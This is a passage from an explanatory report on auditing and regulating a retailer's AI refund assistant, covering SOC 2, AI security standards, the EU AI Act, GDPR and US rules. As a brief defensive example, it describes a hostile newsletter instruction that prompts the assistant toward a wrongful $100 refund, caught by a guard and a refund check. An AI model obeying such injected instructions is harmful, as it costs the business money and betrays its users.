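Companies that sell software to other businesses are more likely to deal with SOC 2. An independent accounting firm examines a supplier's controls and reports on them for the supplier's customers. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the criteria. ControlForge's *SOC 2* (2026), a vendor's guide, describes the report as legally voluntary but effectively mandatory for software firms selling to large US companies.

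The retailer sells kettles to the public, so at present nobody is likely to ask it for one. But if it started renting its assistant to 200 smaller shops, they would be trusting it with their customers' emails and their own money, and they couldn't all send someone to inspect the refund code.

In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls, as designed and in place on a single date, are suitable for meeting the criteria. A Type II report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and the auditor also tests operating effectiveness, or whether the controls worked as described throughout that period. If an engineer had switched off the guard model for three weeks in August, a Type I report dated 30 November would not mention it, but a Type II report for June to November should if the auditor's tests covered those weeks.

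Sampling can miss shorter gaps. Suppose the nightly test failed to run on 9 of the 183 nights in that period, and the auditor picks 25 nights at random. The chance of picking none of the 9 is about 26%. If the retailer keeps structured records, the auditor can check all 183 nights with one query and compare the records with the scheduler's log.

Auditors often test only a few cases of an automated control. The refund check does the same thing every time, so a few test calls, together with evidence that nobody changed the code, can support a conclusion about millions of refunds. This reasoning doesn't work for the guard model, so the auditor needs its monthly test results and has to examine how the retailer chose the test attacks.

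Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add any of the other four categories: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity is about whether a system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation, so a wrong refund or a false returns period falls under it. Schellman, an audit firm, says companies seldom include this category because it has mostly applied to businesses such as payroll providers and claims processors, but considers it very relevant to AI. The smaller shops should look for it, because a report on security alone could be entirely favourable even if the assistant misstates the returns policy every day.

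### What auditors now ask about AI

Most available accounts of current practice come from firms that sell audits or advice, and none gives figures for how many auditors ask which questions. The accounts consistently describe audits moving towards named systems and tested evidence.

Giordano (2026), in *What auditors are testing in 2026 that they weren't in 2024*, describes five areas that auditors have added since 2024. For risk mitigation, which includes supplier risk, auditors used to accept a questionnaire but now test a sample. They also expect a company's risk assessment to name its AI vendors, its retrieval pipelines and the points where a person reviews the output. The retailer could provide most of this information from its traces and control records.

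Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, suggests controls that companies can present under the existing criteria, including a record of every model version, checks on input data, logs of errors in the output, continuous monitoring for drift, and rules on who may modify or retrain a model. Several other suggestions concern training data, which a deployer that rents its model never handles. For those, the retailer has to rely on the provider's SOC 2 report.

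That report may cover the provider's servers and staff, but it does not cover the retailer's system prompt, help pages or refund tool. SOC 2 reports also commonly list controls the customer is expected to operate, such as managing its own access keys. The retailer should match each of these to one of its own control records, because otherwise each company may assume the other is operating the control.

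Auditors may also become less tolerant of vague descriptions of controls. In an article on how AI is changing the discovery of software flaws, EY warns that a description such as "vulnerabilities are tracked, prioritized and remediated based on risk" may no longer be enough. For a generative AI application, "we monitor AI outputs" is similarly vague.

A Cloud Security Alliance research note on the gap between SOC 2 and AI lists evidence that auditors request. The alliance, an industry body, produced the note with machine assistance, so its claims are worth tracing to their sources. The list appears to come from SOC2Auditors, a website that advises companies to translate each AI risk, such as data poisoning, into a control under an existing criterion. The advice is sensible, but the site is weak evidence of what auditors do.

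The note's concern about the quality of SOC 2 reports is better supported. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that firms are performing more of these examinations, and that peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, need to identify the risks this creates. The article doesn't show that reports on AI are worse than others.

### Whether the AICPA has issued criteria for AI

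The AICPA has no AI-specific SOC 2 criteria in force. Tevora (2026), a security consultancy, confirmed in August that the published criteria were still those of 2017. In 2022, the AICPA left the criteria unchanged and updated only the points of focus, which describe what meeting a criterion might involve (EY, 2022).

In October 2026 the AICPA published an exposure draft, a proposal for public comment, of new SOC 2 criteria for 2027. The Cloud Security Alliance note, which reported that no such draft existed, is therefore out of date. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft reorganises the criteria and adds points of focus on model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, AI governance, training data, automated decisions and the disclosure of AI-generated output. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria,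 they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

Two of the additions, "prompt manipulation" and "model monitoring", closely match the retailer's input validation and behaviour tracking, respectively. But a point of focus is weaker than a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the current criteria, a company's controls need not address every point, and the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. Unless the final version changes this, a supplier could receive a favourable report without any specific defence against prompt injection, although it would find it harder to explain why it had none.

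The AICPA has produced two other AI documents or services this autumn that are easy to confuse with the draft. One is a practice aid for auditors of financial statements, described in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). It covers how a company's use of AI affects its accounts and how auditors use AI themselves, so the smaller shops would learn nothing from it about the retailer's assistant.

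The other is a certification for AI systems and agents, which the AICPA offers with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners, who sell the certification, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The offer suggests that the AICPA expects some customers to want more than an ordinary SOC 2 report.

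### Five other standards

The smaller shops might ask for a different certificate, or a European customer might name a European standard. Five are likely to come up.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same kind of management system to AI. To be certified under either, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls, justify its choices and review the results. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls with instructions for auditors. HITRUST runs a certification scheme that began in US healthcare and now includes requirements for AI security. ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in EN 304 223.

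| Standard | Input validation | Output verification | Behaviour tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Secure coding and application requirements, with nothing specific to prompts | Measures against data leaks | Monitoring of networks, systems and applications for anomalies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Quality and origin of data; no particular filter | Testing of the AI system; no particular check on each reply | Monitoring in operation, with event logs while the system is in use |
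| AI Controls Matrix | A control of its own | A control of its own | Logging and monitoring controls |
| HITRUST | At least monthly monitoring of inputs, including whether filters work | At least monthly monitoring of outputs, including whether filters work | The same monthly monitoring, for signs of attack or compromise |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Checks and sanitisation of data and inputs | Evaluation of outputs during testing | Logs, and monitoring for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security |

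The two ISO standards are the least specific about the model itself. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would give the smaller shops evidence that the retailer manages its AI risks in an orderly way, with someone responsible for owning and reviewing each risk. The shops could not learn from it whether a guard model screens emails, because the retailer chooses its own controls.

The AI Controls Matrix separates the duties of different companies, which suits an application built on a rented model. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for model providers include reviewing training data licences and contracts with outside data suppliers. An auditor who applied these guidelines to the retailer would spend time looking for documents the retailer doesn't have. Before the audit begins, the retailer should ask which role the auditor is assessing.

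HITRUST comes closest to a testable requirement. It requires organisations to monitor prompts and responses at least monthly, both to detect anomalies that could indicate an attack and to confirm that filters and other guardrails work as expected. Every HITRUST assessment that includes AI security contains this requirement. Assessors examine the organisation's policy and procedure, then check whether it has implemented the monitoring, measures the results and deals with the problems it finds.

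Even this requirement doesn't state how many requests someone must examine, and the retailer's assistant handles about three million between monthly reviews. HITRUST's example of an implementation test largely repeats the requirement's wording and specifies neither an attack to send nor a result that counts as a failure. Monthly monitoring would also be too slow for most of the faults that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. The retailer can meet the requirement with its nightly test and monthly attack test, but a company that read a few hundred prompts once a month might meet it too.

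ETSI's standard is the only one of the five whose wording clearly covers slow drift as well as sudden change. Because it is a security standard, it covers only changes that could affect security. That would probably include a gradual increase in wrongful refunds, but might not include a gradual increase in wrong answers about toasters.

### What access control, encryption and change management still do

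The older controls tend to matter more than the AI controls for most of the ways the retailer could lose money or data, though a customer reading a long list of AI controls might conclude the reverse. The table compares the two groups on six failures.

| Failure | Access control, encryption or change management | The three newer controls |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks for details of Helen's order | Access control refuses to load the order | A guard model finds nothing wrong with the question |
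| A thief copies the disk that holds the traces | Encryption makes the copy unreadable | No effect |
| An engineer tries to release an unapproved prompt | Change management blocks the release | Behaviour tracking may notice afterwards, if answers change |
| The newsletter asks for a $100 refund | Helen and the assistant are both authorised users | The guard may flag the email; the refund check refuses the call |
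| The provider alters the model without notice | No change request exists to review | The nightly test may reveal the difference |
| The assistant promises 60 days for returns | No effect | A comparison with the stored returns period catches it |

Access control is deterministic, unlike a guard model, whose judgements are probabilistic. If the assistant's credentials cannot open another customer's order, no wording in an email will change that. Access control is vulnerable to the confused-deputy problem, however, because it does not check why an authorised assistant is paying a refund. The old and new controls overlap here, because the refund check's test of who owns the order is itself a form of access control.

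Encryption protects data from people who get hold of it in storage or on the network. It stops helping once the software decrypts the data and gives it to the model, so a courier's phone number in a reply can still reach the wrong customer over an encrypted connection. Output verification covers that case, but it can't replace encryption because an attacker who steals the stored traces bypasses the output checks.

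Change management covers only changes that someone proposes. For these, it gives the retailer a reviewer, a test result and an old version to restore. It misses changes made at the provider, and a reviewer who approves a friendlier system prompt may not realise that it will make refunds more generous. Behaviour tracking measures the effect of a change but doesn't show who changed what. To interpret a sudden drop in the nightly pass rate, the person on duty needs the change management records, starting with the list of that day's releases.

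If the retailer could make only one improvement, narrowing the assistant's permissions would probably help more than a better guard, because it also limits the loss from attacks nobody has thought of. The case for the newer controls is strongest when the assistant needs broad access to be useful, and when the problem is a plain error, which older security controls were never meant to catch.

### Whether AI needs its own criteria

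Accountants and standards bodies disagree about whether auditors can assess all of this under the criteria they already have.

Those who think existing frameworks can cover AI controls have a good practical argument. NIST builds its overlays on SP 800-53 because organisations already have staff and procedures for implementing it, and a separate AI catalogue would duplicate most of that work. The accounting firm Baker Tilly points out that the SOC 2 criteria require companies to achieve certain outcomes but leave the method open. AAFCPAs (2026), also an accounting firm, recommends matching each AI risk to the relevant existing category, so that prompt injection is treated as a security risk and a wrong answer as a failure of processing integrity.

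Broad criteria also stay relevant longer. If the AICPA had written detailed rules for generative AI in 2023, the rules would probably have focused on chatbots and overlooked assistants that pay refunds. OWASP renumbered most of the entries in its list of LLM risks between two editions. A company that had to satisfy an old list might spend its budget defending against older attacks. NIST's outline also supports broad criteria, because its eleven samples needed new guidance but no new requirements.

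One argument for separate criteria is that customers may not be able to tell from SOC 2 reports which product is safer, because auditors assess controls against commitments that each company makes itself. The retailer has promised that its guard will detect at least half of attacks in testing. A competitor might promise only "to screen incoming messages for malicious content" and keep that promise with a guard that detects one attack in ten. Both could receive a favourable opinion, and a small shop comparing the two reports might reasonably think the products equally safe.

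Broad criteria also rely on auditors to think of the right questions. An auditor who has never heard of indirect prompt injection won't ask whether the software checks help pages. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists the audit team's competence among the issues AI raises for these examinations, and higher volumes leave less time for each one. A written item on prompt manipulation would at least bring the question to every auditor's attention. The moderate baseline, for example, omits output filtering, so a company can follow it carefully and never consider the subject.

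Generative AI does fit under the headings of the existing criteria, as their supporters argue. Every control in this report has a counterpart in SP 800-53, and a parallel catalogue would mostly repeat it. But neither side's proposal fully solves the problem of the competitor's weak guard. HITRUST already specifically requires monitoring of prompts and responses, and a guard that detects one attack in ten could still meet that requirement if the company expected that performance. A fixed minimum detection rate wouldn't work either, because rates depend heavily on the test set, as Liu's results for PIGuard showed.

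Disclosure would help more. A supplier could state in its report which inputs it checks, what share of each type of attack its guard detected, and how much money the assistant can move without approval. A small shop could then see the difference between the two guards, or ask an adviser to explain it. These disclosures would fit in the AICPA's description criteria, a separate set of criteria for how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA opened a consultation in November on revising them.

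## Legal duties to monitor, keep records and protect personal data

A SOC 2 report is optional for the retailer, but the law may require it to monitor its assistant, keep some records and delete others. Suppose it also sells to customers in the European Union. Most of the detailed monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act do not cover an assistant like this one, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers every email the retailer stores about those customers.

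### Who is a provider under the AI Act

In the AI Act, "provider" covers both the company that supplies the model and anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The retailer built its assistant around a rented model and runs it under its own brand, so it is probably both provider and deployer. If it rented the assistant to 200 smaller shops, the shops would be deployers and the retailer would be their provider. The model's supplier has separate duties for general-purpose models.

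The Act's duties on logging, robustness, monitoring and incident reporting apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or because of its use, such as in biometrics, education, employment, credit assessment or law enforcement (Annex III).

Neither list includes answering questions about returns or refunding kettles, so the retailer's assistant is not high-risk and the six articles below do not apply to it. It would become high-risk if the retailer used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments, which is credit assessment, or to rate its support staff. The retailer should rule out such uses in the assistant's documentation, because adding one as a new feature could make all six articles apply.

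The retailer does have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. One requires providers of text-generating systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to comply.

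### The dates now in force

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic event logs | Provider | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
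| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Same |
| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider | Same |
| 26 | Monitor use, suspend it if there is a risk, report incidents, keep logs for at least six months | Deployer | Same |
| 72 | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

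The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, but these articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The two articles therefore seem to have little practical effect before then.

The amended Article 111(2) supports that reading. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For a generative AI application, the exemption may not last long, because a new model or a new tool might count as a significant design change, though a corrected spelling in the system prompt surely would not.

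### What the six articles require

Suppose the retailer builds a second assistant, which decides who may pay in instalments, and launches it in January 2028. This one is high-risk, and the retailer is both its provider and its deployer.

*Article 12* of the amended Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), a copy of the original text, gives three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring, and letting deployers monitor operation. A trace that records versions, check results and final actions would serve all three. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, and it does not require the retailer to log the full text of every conversation.

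*Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and does not name prompt injection, but it requires measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which should cover prompt injection. Under the July amendment, a product that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The retailer would still have to demonstrate accuracy and robustness.

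Articles 19 and 26 both require a company to keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under its control. If the retailer rented the instalment assistant to smaller shops and held all the logs itself, the duty would fall mainly on the retailer.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions from the provider leave this duty unclear. The article's other requirements are more specific. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out.

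*Article 72* requires the provider to collect performance data "actively and systematically" under a written plan. The retailer's nightly test and graded sample would fit that description, but waiting for complaints would not. The amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

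Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful $100 refund would not qualify, but an instalment assistant that illegally turned down applicants because of their ethnicity probably would. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

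A deployer that discovers the incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the law firm Freshfields' account of the Commission's consultation on incident reporting, a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

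Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who find a fault should therefore suspend the system, save the exact version with its logs, and run experiments, such as prompt edits, on a copy.

### Personal data in stored prompts and replies

The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, while the GDPR requires a company to delete personal data once it no longer needs them. Under the AI Act's amended Article 2(7), data protection law continues to apply, so a company with a high-risk system has to comply with both laws.

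The GDPR gives most duties to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The retailer is the controller for its customers' emails. The model's supplier is usually a processor, which may use the data only on the retailer's instructions and under a written contract. If the supplier also trained its own models on the emails, it would be a controller for that purpose and would need its own legal basis.

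Purpose limitation means that the retailer must state why it collects personal data and must not reuse the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. Helen Marsh emailed to get a refund for her kettle. Checking her email for attacks is closely related to handling it safely, and the GDPR's recitals recognise network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary. Using the email to train a new guard model is further from her purpose, and using it for advertising is further still. The retailer should define these purposes separately and restrict who can use the log for each.

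Data minimisation limits data to what each purpose requires, which is a legal reason to store message text separately from the rest of the trace. Redaction before storage also helps, but the numbered placeholders remain personal data as long as the retailer can reverse them.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for deleting logs. In 2021 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended keeping security logs for six months to a year in most cases, which fits the AI Act's minimum. But the recommendation covers records of who did what in a system, so it does little to justify keeping full conversations for a year.

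Helen also has a right to a copy of her personal data, including her stored messages, the assistant's replies about her, and probably the guard's score for her email. The retailer must remove other people's details, such as those of the neighbour who took in her parcel, where disclosure would harm their rights. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but was not generally entitled to the employees' names. The retailer should therefore expect customers to ask for the reasons recorded in its access log.

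The retailer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, such as a leak of stored conversations, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This deadline is much shorter than most of those in Article 73. Of the incident-reporting duties, this one is the most likely to matter for the refund assistant.

### A deletion request for audit evidence

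Suppose Helen asks the retailer on 10 November to delete everything about her kettle. The retailer kept the full text of the conversation because it led to a refund, and its auditor has just selected that refund for a SOC 2 report covering June to November. The retailer has one month to respond, or up to three for a complex request.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives Helen a right to have her data deleted in certain cases, for example if the retailer no longer needs the data, or if she objects and the retailer has no overriding reason to keep them. The exceptions include data that the retailer needs for legal claims or to comply with a legal obligation. That obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so neither a contract that promises customers a SOC 2 report nor a duty under US law counts.

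Audit evidence is not an exception by itself. The retailer could argue that it has an overriding interest in keeping the text for a short, documented period, but the argument is weak if the auditor can test the refund check without reading Helen's email. It is best to decide separately whether to keep each part of the record.

| What the retailer holds | Reason to keep it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
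| The $34 refund, with date and order number | Tax and accounting law, if a member state's law requires it | Keep for the legal period |
| Text of the email and reply | Audit evidence only | Delete |
| The same text, if the refund is in dispute | Legal claims | Keep until the dispute ends, with restricted access |
| The newsletter's hostile instruction | Testing the guard | Keep the sentence without Helen's details |
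| Check results and version numbers | Evidence that the controls ran | Keep, but remove the link to Helen |
| Copies at the model's supplier | None | Instruct the supplier to delete them |

If the text matters, the auditor can examine the original within the one-month period. Otherwise, the remaining record still shows that the code refused $100 and paid $34. Removing the link to Helen takes care, because the order number in the tax record could identify her if the trace also contains it. So could a digest of her email, if the retailer can still match it to her.

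Someone could also hide a failure by erasing the conversation that shows it and blaming a privacy request. The log entry for each erasure should therefore include the date of the request and who approved it. The auditor can then compare a sample of deletions with the requests customers sent.

Backups are harder to edit. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a nearly identical law, accepts that data may remain in a backup until the company overwrites it. Until then, the company must put the data "beyond use" and tell the person clearly what will happen to the data.

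The answer is different for the instalment assistant. Once the high-risk rules apply, EU law will require its logs to be kept for six months, so Helen could not have them deleted early on request. But the AI Act makes this requirement subject to data protection law, while the GDPR makes deletion subject to legal obligations, so each provision depends on the other. The retailer can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping message text out of the required logs and storing it separately for a shorter time.

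### US banks

Bank regulators required model monitoring long before generative AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance that became the industry's standard reference. They told banks to keep monitoring models in use, compare predictions with outcomes, and have models validated by people independent of the developers.

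The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaces that guidance and is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists three other documents that the agencies withdrew at the same time, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. A control record that cites SR 11-7 as a current requirement therefore needs correcting.

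The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI models because, as the OCC says in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It does cover other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance could therefore apply to the small classifier guarding a bank's generative assistant but not to the assistant itself.

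The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks that use generative AI must still follow consumer protection, lending and security laws, and independent validation and outcome testing are still good ways to check these systems. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, banks have a monitoring duty, which they meet by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law.

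### Health data under HIPAA

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information held by health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle such data for them. It does not cover the retailer, even if a customer mentions that a faulty kettle burned her hand, but it would cover a clinic that used a similar assistant to answer patients' questions.

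The audit-control standard in HIPAA's Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. The US health department adopted it in 2003. A separate provision requires regular review of audit logs and access reports, so a clinic that stored every trace but never reviewed them would not comply.

The standard does not list which events to log. For the clinic's assistant, a sensible record would include who asked, which patient records the software retrieved, what the model's tools did and which staff later opened the conversation. A model supplier that receives patients' messages normally becomes a "business associate", which must sign a contract and comply with the Security Rule too.

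HIPAA requires organisations to keep their security policies, and written records of the actions it requires, for six years. It does not clearly extend that period to every raw log entry, so the clinic should document which records it keeps and why. Patients can see their records and ask for corrections, but they have no general right to deletion, so Helen's request would turn out differently under HIPAA.

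The audit-control standard covers system activity, not the quality of answers, so an assistant could give a patient the wrong dose and still have a perfect access log. The clinic therefore needs output verification and behaviour tracking for reasons beyond compliance with this rule.

### US federal agencies

The monitoring requirement for US federal agencies comes closest to behaviour tracking. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office as memorandum M-25-21, sets out the requirement. The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services. An assistant that decides benefit claims would normally qualify, but one that only gives an office's opening hours would not. The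 memorandum's definition of AI explicitly includes generative AI.

Agencies must test high-impact systems and have people review them periodically, where feasible. Monitoring must be able to detect "changes to an AI system after deployment", as well as changes in its data or the context of its use. That wording covers a provider's unannounced model update and a shift in what people ask. Before deployment, an agency that cannot inspect a rented model must test it another way, for example by sending it queries and observing the replies.

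The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document these practices, and an agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after a written risk assessment, but has to recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it. Like the other laws, the memorandum sets no error rate that must trigger an alarm, so each agency has to choose its own thresholds.

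As an ordinary deployer, the retailer has no duties under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which bind large developers of the most capable models.
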